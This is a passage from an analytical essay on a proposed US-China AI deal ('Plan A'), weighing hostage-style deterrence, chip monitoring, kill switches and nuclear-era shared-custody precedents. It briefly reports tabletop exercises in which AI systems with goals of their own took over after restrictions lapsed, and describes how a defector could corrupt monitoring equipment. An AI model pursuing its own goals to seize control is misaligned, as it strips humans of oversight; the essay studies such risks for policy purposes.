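The loss would also go well beyond data centres. If chip factories survived, a defector could quickly build more chips, and its robots could quickly build more factories. Davidson notes that Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special zones that the rival could easily destroy. Carrying out the threat would then mean destroying most of the physical economy. He recalls that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against such destruction.

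Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and says they should be, because he wants a threat that governments would carry out only to stop something even worse. He thinks that, roughly, AI projects that alarm other powers a little would go ahead after some protest, while those that terrify them would not happen.

In an interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo what would happen if a country bet that its rivals would not carry out their threat. He described a scenario in which a new president favours AI and some American companies believe they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are not quite convinced, but they don't think the danger is great enough to justify ruining their economies, so they let the companies proceed and hope for the best. He still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had several years to study the problem and governments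 that were really frightened would have acted.

That last argument is weaker than the others, because a government that would have to wreck its own economy to stop a rival has a strong motive to believe the rival's project is safe. Kokotajlo himself says his team's greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

The AI Futures Project has also tested the idea in about 100 tabletop exercises. Roughly ten began with Washington and Beijing already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In about two of the failures, a new administration lifted the restrictions after a few years, AI companies raced to superintelligence, and AI systems with goals of their own took over. In at least one of these games, the players had chosen a cruder deal that limited computing power but did not make the research visible to the other side. The plan's own designers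 ran these games, and there were only a handful, but these failures came through a change of government, which no inspection regime can prevent.

### Speed and defended sites

Even a determined government might respond too late. Davidson points out that if detecting a breach took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the defector might have smuggled out its weights and methods, giving it a head start in rebuilding. He describes how a careful defector would first corrupt the monitoring equipment, then start the explosion in secret, continually copy out the results, and prepare to defend its own data centres while destroying its rival's.

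Schelling's condition for a stable exchange of hostages was that neither side could protect its own by striking first. American troops flown into Mongolia could break that condition, as could a secret way around the kill switches. Davidson suggests keeping the owner's armed forces out of the host country and its surroundings. This would leave American engineers in Mongolia without American protection, which is presumably the intention, but a president would find it difficult to explain.

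To prevent hesitation, he proposes that highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. An automatic response would raise q considerably, but it would also raise e, the chance that an honest party loses its hostage by mistake. In a false alarm, both countries would lose a large part of their economies. Automatic bombing would also fit poorly with the human role in major military decisions that Trump and Xi reportedly endorsed in Shenzhen. The kill switches would be a milder remedy.

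More participants would further complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy all of them alone. Washington would have to trust Beijing to destroy the ones near China, and China and Europe might instead agree to race together.

### Settling disputes short of destruction

Most disagreements would be about research that looks risky to one government and acceptable to the other. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new skills while in use. The technique would be very profitable but would undermine safety checks done before a model is used. Chinese regulators are content with the research, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until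 Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is hardly an agreement. A treaty normally narrows what the parties can fight about. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, for example, was designed to produce outcomes other than those that raw power would dictate. Plan A has detailed rules for making AI research visible and for destroying data centres, but almost nothing in between. The critique asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and expects governments to refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy on such terms. An unstable American president might order data centres destroyed for reasons unrelated to AI, and officials in Beijing would consider that before signing.

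The critic doubts the omission is an accident, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to displease Beijing. Two partners with equal votes deadlock, as they would in a joint laboratory, and neither is likely to give a third country the tie-breaking vote.

One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. The writer argued that visible research and a mutual threat would still be better than the present race, even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute, and said the team would welcome a better scheme. This answers whether the world would be safer with the deal than without it, but barely addresses the critic's harder point that the missing procedure might stop governments from signing.

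If the kill switches could also slow a rival's chips, as the Oxford report on verification suggests, they might supply part of what is missing by giving governments a response stronger than complaining but less severe than wrecking an economy. But governments might then use this milder penalty in quarrels about tariffs, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

### Why would Mongolia or Canada agree?

When Rodriguez suggested that Canadians might protest against hosting a hostile power's data centres as targets, Kokotajlo answered that the plan doesn't depend on Canada. He thinks a number of countries would be eager to host them. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might fear being left out, so it could ask for money, a view of what the data centres were doing, or part ownership in return for the land. A host would also gain hard power because it could destroy the buildings on its territory,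 so Kokotajlo calls putting data centres in another country "a huge concession" to it. He thinks negotiations over who may destroy what could plausibly fail.

Dave Friedman (not the economist who analysed the hostage problem) is much less hopeful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He complains that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as strategically convenient. He argues that countries that make chips, supply equipment or host data centres have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits.

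The two host countries also differ. Mongolia is landlocked between China and Russia, so nearly everything heavy that an American data centre needed would have to cross one of them. Beijing could delay spare parts at the border for months without using force. Canada has ports on three oceans, but China would be placing its chips in a close American ally, whereas Mongolia might try to stay on good terms with everyone.

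### Progress with fewer chips, and hidden projects

The threat of destroying data centres would not deter a state that didn't need them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that everyone would then have it because Plan A makes companies publish their ideas. This reader would rather restrict what researchers may tell each other, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

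Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the efficient algorithm and could run it without the other knowing. A member of the team was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge which systems were safe. The team also considers such a discovery unlikely. People have been thinking about brain-like designs for a long time, and the team sees few past cases of a sudden improvement that worked with far less computing than the leading models used.

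Plan A also creates a smaller version of the problem. Companies publish new algorithms that governments then forbid them to use. Davidson observes that a defector could adopt all of these accumulated techniques at once. Mutual destruction can reduce the world's stock of chips to its 2029 level, but it can't erase what researchers have learned.

The scenario's example of a hidden project is a Chinese data centre that runs on smuggled chips and sits beneath a hydroelectric power station. About 99% of the computing power useful for AI is in large data centres that governments can declare and inspect, and the team expects a secret project to have only about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. It estimates around a 10% chance that such a project matches top human experts undetected by 2040, and a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then.

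Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who believes 100,000 hidden chips could reach superintelligence in two years should believe that the openly declared data centres could do it in a few months, and so should be even more alarmed by the present race. If progress instead depends heavily on chips, hidden projects are slow and the deal is easier to enforce. This is a good reply to the claim that hidden projects make a deal pointless. It is less reassuring to a government that has signed one, because the declared projects would be holding back while the hidden one was not.

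A country might also want a secret project even if the project never won. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog remarks that China would gain from slowing the United States even if its own hidden work failed. And smuggling could prevent an agreement between two sincere governments. Kokotajlo imagines Beijing truthfully telling Washington that it can't account for chips smugglers have scattered around China, and Washington assuming that Beijing is lying.

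### Fewer new chips, or one shared site

Davidson would prefer that governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would have to spend years building chips, so there would be less need to threaten anybody's economy. He also argues that this policy would be easier to reverse. If software turned out to be the more dangerous path, governments could allow more chips, whereas they would be very reluctant to tear down data centres that had already been built.

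Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he defends his own. He thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break safety methods than larger copies of familiar ones, and that a tenfold loss of efficiency for safety is bearable if computing power grows tenfold in a year or two. Neither man claims to be certain. Davidson's version reduces the gain from cheating, but it also reduces the penalty, because a country with fewer new chips has less to lose by leaving the deal.

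Washington and Beijing could instead put all their new chips into one site and run it jointly. Monitoring would be much easier because staff from both countries would work in every hall. The two governments would not need to publish their algorithms, so a hidden project would have less to copy. But they would have to agree on what to train, which brings back the vetoes and deadlocks of a joint laboratory. A single dangerous model or a fire could also affect everything at the site.

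Seizing a shared site would also be worth far more. Under Plan A, a government that overruns its rival's data centres finds wrecked machines, and its own data centres remain exposed to retaliation. At a shared site it might capture working chips that belong to both governments, and the loser would have nothing left within reach to destroy. With the 2040 shares, the pooled site would hold 55% of the world's computing power. Seizing it would gain the United States 20 percentage points and China 35, so China, which had put in less, would be more tempted. The two governments could remove the prize by wiring the site to destroy itself when soldiers arrived, but either could then wipe out both programmes by sending a few soldiers there.

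## How much must each side stand to lose if the prize is a decisive lead?

A government that sent those soldiers would expect to gain more than it lost. The hostage condition given earlier assumes that the holder can still punish a cheat after the cheating succeeds. That may not be true if the prize is a decisive lead, because the cheat might become strong enough to ignore the holder.

### Why promises fail when power shifts

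Political scientists first studied this problem in ordinary wars. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments fight when both would prefer a settlement. One is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength, so the other misjudges what it will accept. The other is the commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the settlement later.

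In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. The attacker fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect an invasion. The war doesn't result from a misunderstanding, because in his model each state knows exactly what the other wants. His example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. He doubts that Germany's fear caused the war by itself, though it made Berlin readier to risk one.

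Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. The prospect of future dealings can't deter either of them from shooting, because the victim would be dead.

How big does the shift have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives an answer. Suppose war would destroy a fraction d of everything the two states are contending over, and the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. If both governments care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the declining state will fight now when

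Δ > d / (1 − d).

If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points in a state's chance of winning is enough to justify an attack. If war destroys a quarter, the fall must exceed 33 points. If it destroys half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so no shift in power could justify an attack.

In the earlier example, the laggard's chance of winning dropped from 40% to 5%. By Powell's rule, it would fight if war destroyed less than about 26% of what was at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more, which is a good reason to doubt that Washington or Beijing would start one over AI. But a raid on a few data centres might destroy very little if the fighting stopped there. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant as one state approaches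 superintelligence. I suspect most of this risk comes from governments that believe they can keep an attack small.

### A penalty that only failed cheats pay

Suppose a state that has posted a hostage considers a secret dash for a decisive lead. Call the prize W, the value of continued cooperation R, and the chance that the dash succeeds p. If it succeeds, the state has W and can ignore the forfeit. If it fails, the state still has R but loses the hostage, worth H. On average the dash brings pW + (1 − p)(R − H), and honesty brings R, so honesty pays as long as

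H ≥ p(W − R) / (1 − p).

The table uses invented values of 1,000 for the prize and 100 for cooperation.

| Chance of success | Hostage needed | If the other side punishes only half of failures | If a failed dash also ends cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 30% | 386 | 771 | 286 |
| 50% | 900 | 1,800 | 800 |

The value of the hostage needed to deter a dash for the lead rises steeply with the dash's chance of success. If that chance is 90%, the hostage would have to be worth 8,100, about eight times the prize. A hostage worth as much as cooperation deters only a dash whose chance of success is 10% or less.

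The basic condition assumes that the other side notices and punishes every failed dash. A secret project that fails quietly may go unnoticed, and if half of the failures go unpunished, the hostage must be twice as large. Better monitoring looks cheaper than doubling the hostage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, report that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

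The condition also assumes that a state that cheats and fails keeps the benefits of cooperation. If the deal collapsed instead, the state would lose those benefits too, and the hostage could be worth 100 less. This is why the table shows zero at a 10% chance of success. A state that gains a lot from an agreement can therefore post a smaller hostage and still be believed.

With the 5% chance of wrongful loss used earlier, an honest state that posted a hostage worth 900 would also lose 45 on average, nearly half of what it would gain from cooperation.

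The values of p and W that matter are the potential cheat's own estimates, so it takes a larger hostage to deter an overconfident government than a realistic one. Powell adds that a ruling faction may choose a war that leaves its country worse off if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. A president who expected a lead in AI to secure his party's future might likewise value that lead more than his country should.

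### What a data centre is worth as a bond

The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. That implies a total value of roughly $10 billion. If value rises in proportion to power, a one-gigawatt site would be worth about $100 billion.

Suppose a government valued a decisive lead at $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year, and cooperation at $1 trillion. If it thought a dash for the lead had a 10% chance of success, it would have to post $1 trillion in collateral, or ten one-gigawatt sites. At 30% it would have to post about 39 sites, and at 50% it would have to post 90. Ten trillion dollars is a low value for a lead that nobody could resist.

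Pausing a site threatens a much smaller loss than destroying it. By Carnegie's figures, losing a year of operation at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $5 billion, a twentieth of the site's value. The cost might be higher, because customers who lose a service they are using may not come back. Even so, a stop key that only interrupts work puts little at risk unless the interruption lasts for years.

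The cost of building a site abroad also doesn't work as a hostage, because the owner loses that money whether or not it keeps its promises. If a remote site opened two years later than one at home, the owner would lose about a tenth of the site's value. Accepting that loss could show that the owner was serious when it signed, but it wouldn't deter cheating afterwards.

At the 30% yearly loss of value assumed earlier, a bond of chips worth 386 would be worth 93 after four years, too little to deter even a dash with a 10% chance of success. AI progress also shrinks the bond relative to the number of chips a frontier training run needs. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and experts think a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. A bond of 200,000 chips would have been enough for eight GPT-4 runs at once, but would be at most a tenth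 of the chips needed for a run that used millions.

Chips have a major advantage over money as a hostage because a state that pledges them has fewer left to race with, whereas a state that deposits $100 billion in a foreign bank can still race with every machine it owns. If pledging chips cut a state's chance of success from 30% to 10%, the required hostage would fall from 386 to 100. Taking chips out of a state's control may therefore do more for an agreement than threatening to destroy them.

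### Would a covert project succeed?

According to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, the Plan A team estimates that a covert project in its scenario has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. The team concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth starting.

The estimate rests mainly on how little computing power a government could hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could trace most chips through customer records. The biggest data centres are as large as small cities and hard to hide. The scenario's team expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a project running on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade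 to reach a decisive advantage.

Two of the plan's figures mentioned earlier give a similar answer. If a tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, a project with a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' computing power would be about 11 times slower. In *AI 2040*, the deal comes about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, so the hidden project would need around 11 years. This estimate is rough and depends heavily on how much computing power is hidden. The project would need about five years with a tenth of the laboratories' computing power and about two years with a third.

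The number of chips smuggled into China gives a rough idea of how many it could hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts this at roughly a third of China's total, which would mean China holds about 2 million H100 equivalents, or 9% of the world's computing power.

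The October 2025 estimate used earlier gave China only 231,000 chips, less than Epoch's lowest figure for smuggled chips alone, so it presumably leaves out most of the stock. A Chinese bond of 200,000 chips would be 87% of China's chips by that estimate and 10% by the other, so Washington could hardly judge how much China stood to lose.

Beijing may know about the smuggled chips, and many probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres, so to hide them the government would have to take them from companies that are using them. But they are the chips with the least reliable customer records. If a third of China's chips were smuggled, inspectors who wanted to account for 98.5% of the total would have to find more than 95 of every 100 smuggled ones. The 10% estimate therefore looks optimistic to me if Beijing plans to cheat from the first day, and more reasonable if it is tempted only after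 the inspectors have finished counting.

Even if the estimate is right, a covert project may still be worth starting. With the invented values above and no penalty, a project with a 10% chance of success brings 190 on average (a tenth of 1,000 plus nine tenths of 100), against 100 for honesty. Even a 2% chance brings 118. The project becomes a bad bet only if failure leaves a state worse off than honesty would, either through a forfeit or through the expense of the project itself.

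The earlier objection, that China would gain from slowing the United States even if its hidden project failed, is partly right. American progress would slow just as much if China kept its promises, so the slowdown is a reason to sign, not to cheat. But Washington could therefore learn little about Beijing's intentions from its signature. And if nobody discovered a failed project, Beijing would keep the benefit of the slowdown and forfeit nothing.

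Another reader describes the plan as the United States giving up some of its lead to do several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave. On this view, the bond has to work for only a limited time. That helps because a hidden project's chance of success grows with every year it survives. A bond of 100 that was adequate at first would be far too small once that chance had reached 30%.

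### The leader has more to post, and the follower more to doubt

The United States would need to post more than China because it is closer to a decisive lead. If a dash had a 30% chance of succeeding for the United States and 10% for China, the American hostages would need to be worth 386 and the Chinese ones 100. The demand isn't unreasonable, since the American stock of chips is several times larger, but an American president would have to explain why the country was pledging almost four times as much as its rival.

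Equal bonds would make the imbalance worse, even though they sound fairer. The table applies three rules to the October 2025 counts, in H100 equivalents, for illustration only.

| Rule | US posts | China posts | Left at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200,000 | 200,000 | US 879,000, China 31,000 |
| Equal shares (80%) | 863,000 | 185,000 | US 216,000, China 46,000 |
| Equal remainders | 1,033,000 | 185,000 | 46,000 each |

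If each state placed 200,000 chips in joint custody, the American advantage in chips at home would grow from less than 5:1 to 28:1. If each placed the same share of its chips there, the ratio would not change. For both states to have the same computing power left for a secret dash, the United States would have to put almost 96% of its chips out of its own reach.

Beijing has reason to be suspicious of any offer. CSIS describes an American strategy of restricting China's supply of computing power through export controls while widening the gap through industrial policy and foreign partnerships. A Chinese official might well see a request to send chips abroad as a third part of that strategy. The controls would also make lost chips harder for China to replace, so China would lose more with each chip than the United States would. That is an argument for letting China post fewer chips as hostages.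 But China also has a strong reason to want the deal because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, an enforced tie favours the country that is losing the race.

Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its strength so that others don't attack it. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Washington could do something similar by letting China buy more chips.

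A gift to a rival also strengthens it for the next dispute. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was their fear that he would use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. Giving chips to China could raise the same fear in Washington. Pledging them under a lock that neither state can open alone avoids this, because it weakens the leader without strengthening the follower.

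### Posting chips a few at a time

Schelling's advice to split a deal into small pieces has some support in this theory. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. A state that gives up land becomes weaker and then has to give up more. This could give it a reason to fight at the start, but Fearon showed that the states never fight as long as each small concession changes their strength only slightly.

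Rival states may fight if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, would suddenly shift the balance of power. In Powell's version, the shift must be at least d / (1 − d) to ensure a war, the same threshold as before, where d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth, a shift of about 11 percentage points would be enough.

Two governments that moved chips in monthly batches would need to watch for a batch that shifted much more power than the others. Suppose a frontier training run needs 100,000 chips. Going from 500,000 chips at home to 480,000 changes little, but going from 110,000 to 90,000 takes away the ability to train a frontier model at home. The two governments should cross that threshold at the same time, or use much smaller batches near it. An unexpected discovery that cut the number of chips needed could also shift power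 suddenly, and no schedule would prevent that.

Avoiding war doesn't make the outcome fair, either. In Fearon's model, the stronger state keeps making demands that are just small enough for the weaker one to concede without fighting. A follower that agreed to deliver its chips in batches might end up in the same position if the leader could slow its own deliveries whenever it liked. Tying each American batch to a Chinese one would help, with the American batches larger because the American stock is larger.

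### If no lead is decisive

Many people doubt that AI is a race with a single winner. In written testimony to a US House committee, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want a general-purpose technology to use across industries and public services such as manufacturing, healthcare and education. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes scenarios in which progress is gradual and several competitors share the frontier. Nothing in the evidence so far rules these scenarios out, though they are not forecasts.

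If cheating brought only an ordinary commercial or military advantage, the prize might be worth 150 instead of 1,000. With cooperation still worth 100, the hostage would need to be worth about 6 at a 10% chance of success, 21 at 30% and 50 at 50%. In the dollar example, a state with a 30% chance would have to post about two one-gigawatt sites instead of 39. The hostage could be even smaller, because a state that cheated successfully without becoming invulnerable would lose its hostage too. Under Powell's rule, a declining state also has less reason to attack when power shifts slowly, because it can adjust along the way.

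Joint custody would be less necessary if each government feared only a modest disadvantage. The two might then prefer inspections and an incident channel to a shared site with its vetoes and deadlocks.

The arrangement becomes awkward when the two governments disagree about the prize. If Washington thought it was worth 1,000 and gave itself a 30% chance of winning it, while Beijing thought it was worth 150 and gave itself 10%, the United States would have to post about 70 times as much as China. Washington would then want to know whether Beijing really valued the prize so little, since Beijing would have a strong incentive to say so even if it didn't.

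## What do shared nuclear plants and dual-key weapons show?

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government did not expect that to last. It wanted an arrangement that rivals might trust while it was ahead and that would still protect it once they caught up. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed joint custody of the factories. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants.

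### Plants spread among the countries that feared them

Making a nuclear bomb requires uranium ore and large plants that turn it into plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium with far more of the explosive isotope than the ore has). Barnard and colleagues wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own those plants and to own or lease the useful uranium and thorium in the ground. Governments and companies could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as running small research reactors. Barnard's group thought an authority that did research would attract much better people than one that only policed others.

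*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also admitted that the authority could not defend a plant if the host government sent soldiers to seize it, and that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. It proposed instead that the authority spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, other states could seize similar ones on theirs.

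A plant of this kind is not a hostage, because a government that seizes it forfeits little, which leaves H at roughly zero in the hostage formula. The plan instead reduces the gain from cheating, so the seizing government ends up no further ahead.

The consultants also wanted time to respond to a seizure, so they proposed making the plants as unsuited to bomb-making as engineers could manage. Stockpiles would be small and, where possible, "denatured" (mixed so that they were unsuitable for bombs). The consultants estimated that a state would then need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war. They thought it very important that the warning sign be simple and vivid, such as soldiers marching into an international plant.

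The consultants openly acknowledged that the United States would lose its monopoly if the plan worked. But they pointed out that the country's plants would stay on American soil during the transition, so it would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. They presumably meant this to reassure American readers.

### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His June speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the proposed authority and the spread of plants among countries, but asked only for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Baruch's main addition was that states should agree in advance on penalties for five offences, including the seizure of a plant, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The original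 plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Baruch was trying to raise q, the chance of punishment. He thought a seized plant might yield a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if the government that seized it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He also said the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, which weakened one of the consultants' reasons for expecting a long warning.

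Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). According to *The Manhattan Project*, Washington wanted international control in place before it gave up any bombs, while Moscow wanted the bomb banned before serious talks began. Neither government had changed its position six months later.

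Both positions make sense as responses to a commitment problem. Control would have started with uranium deposits, so Soviet officials would have had to open their mines to foreigners while only the United States had atomic bombs. If Washington had then lost interest, Moscow would have revealed a great deal and received nothing. The United States would have depended on Soviet promises about a vast and closed country if it had disarmed first.

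The veto was another difficulty, because without it Stalin could expect to lose any vote on whether he had broken the rules. The commission, made up of the Security Council's members plus Canada, approved its report in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Council would probably have divided in much the same way.

Stalin may never have wanted a deal. Cables from his papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, adjusting their proposal with some care. They added permanent international inspection after the Americans attacked them for leaving it out. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have abandoned it, and that Stalin had understood that Truman would not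 give up his weapons either.

The refusal therefore shows little about whether shared plants would have worked. It does show that a large majority may support a radical plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies, also finds that such schemes can get broad support. But this plan depended on Moscow's support.

The dispute over the order of steps would recur with AI. An agreement would probably begin with each side counting the other's chips, so China would have to reveal its stock while American companies still had the better models. Beijing would have the same reason as Moscow to ask the United States to do something irreversible first.

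The geography would also work for chips, but only up to a point. In the 2040 scenario described earlier, the United States holds 35% of the world's computing power and China holds 20%. Suppose an international authority took over both shares and split the chips equally between sites in the two countries. If each government later seized the site on its soil, each would have 27.5%, so China would gain 7.5 points and the United States would lose as many. Splitting the chips in proportion to each country's contribution would remove China's gain, but it would also preserve the American lead that made China want the agreement.

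Joint custody of a data centre would not give the same year of warning. Soldiers who seized a uranium plant would still have to make the material and build the bombs, but whoever seized a data centre could start a forbidden training run the same day. Designers would have to create the delay with the chip locks described earlier.

The distinction in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* between knowledge and physical facilities fits AI better. The report estimated, in its chapter on the transition, that disclosing American theory might shorten a rival's programme by a year or so, or perhaps not significantly, because the rival would still need years to build plants and acquire practical skill. A model's weights already contain the practical skill. A rival that copied a finished model would need only enough chips to run it, so disclosure would save it the whole training run.

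### Two keys to one missile

Washington tried a narrower form of shared control with its allies. From 1959 to 1963, British crews operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in England, and the United States supplied the nuclear warheads. A British officer held the key needed to launch the missile, and an American officer held the key needed to arm the warhead. Thirty Jupiter missiles in Italy and fifteen in Turkey were under a similar rule. American law required the warheads to stay in American custody, so the American key let Washington supply missiles to its allies without giving them control of the warheads.

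The keys stopped an ally from firing alone as long as the American stayed at his post and nobody overpowered him. In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs already attached, and in one place the only custodian was a young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, then promoted putting a coded lock, called a permissive action link, inside the weapon. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces. Nobody could arm the warhead without the right code, and later versions of the lock disabled themselves after several wrong guesses.

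The Cuban missile crisis began four months later, before the locks were widely in place. Kennedy apparently did not think the keys were enough. On 22 October, he had the American custodians in Italy and Turkey reminded that no Jupiter should be fired without his specific approval. If anyone tried, they were to destroy the missiles or make them unusable.

The keys also gave the hosts less influence than they seemed to. Britain could refuse to launch a Thor, but it had no key to American missiles elsewhere. Turkey had a similar veto over the Jupiters on its soil, but it had no say when Kennedy secretly promised Moscow to withdraw them as part of the settlement over Cuba, and it did not learn of the promise at the time. Dual keys also did not make the missiles less vulnerable to a first strike. They were tempting targets because they stood above ground and took a long time to prepare for launch.

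Nobody is known to have fired, or tried to fire, a dual-key weapon without the other party's consent, but these weapons were shared between allies who feared the same enemy. Washington worried mainly about a rogue officer or a coup. If an American and a Chinese official each held one key to a data centre, each would suspect the other's whole government.

A two-key rule is also much less disruptive for missiles than for data centres. A missile deters without being fired, so a refusal in peacetime changes nothing. A data centre is useful only while it runs, and its keyholders would have to agree every few days or weeks. The history of the locks is more directly useful, because it suggests that engineers should build the second key into the chip before a crisis instead of giving it to a guard.

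### Ships that no single country could sail away

Beginning in 1960, American officials proposed a more ambitious arrangement, the Multilateral Force. The Kennedy administration promoted a version with 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris nuclear missiles. NATO members would own the fleet jointly, and every crew would include sailors from at least three countries. The United States meant to keep a veto over firing. It hoped the arrangement would satisfy West Germany, which might otherwise want its own bomb.

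Crewing the ships was much easier than resolving the politics. An American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailed with sailors from several NATO countries in 1964 and 1965 to test the idea. But France opposed the fleet, Britain proposed its own plan, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet in December 1964, and it was never built.

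The fleet would have had no host state, so it would have avoided one of the worst problems of a shared AI site. To steal a ship, a government would also have had to win over or overpower sailors from other countries. But a fleet can stay at sea because it carries its own fuel, while a gigawatt data centre depends on a power grid that some state controls.

### American bombs in Turkey during a coup

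In July 2016, doubt about who governed Turkey tested the custody arrangement at Incirlik, a base in the south of the country. By outside estimates, the base held about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters. American personnel had custody of the bombs, but the base was on Turkish land and many of the troops there were Turkish.

On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' planes. The government closed the airspace and cut off outside power to the base, and American forces there ran on generators for about a week. Police arrested the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of joining the plot.

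Nothing happened to the bombs at Incirlik. Vaults, coded locks and American guards protected them, but nobody is known to have tried to take them. The plotters had no evident use for nuclear weapons they could not arm, and the government that defeated them was still an ally. Incirlik is therefore decent evidence that locked weapons can stay secure through a few days of chaos, but much weaker evidence that they would be safe from a host that decides to take them.

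Removing the American bombs from Turkey became politically harder. When Turkey invaded northern Syria in October 2019, *The New York Times* reported that American officials were reviewing plans to evacuate them. One official told the paper that the bombs had essentially become Erdoğan's hostages, since flying them out would in effect end the alliance and leaving them there kept them exposed. Washington had never intended the bombs as hostages, but they became hostages because relations deteriorated while they were in place.

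American data centres in Mongolia could become trapped in the same way, and they would be far easier to disrupt. A bomb in a vault can go without outside power for a week. A one-gigawatt data centre running entirely on diesel generators would burn roughly six million litres a day, which about 200 tanker lorries would have to deliver on the host's roads. The host could therefore shut the data centre down by cutting its grid power and blocking the lorries, even if no treaty gave it the right to do so.

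### Iran's share of a French plant

Eurodif was a more commercial form of sharing. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded the company in 1973 to build a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden left the following year, and Iran took over its 10% stake in 1975. Iran held the stake by owning 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output. The shah's government had also lent $1 billion to Eurodif and the French Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

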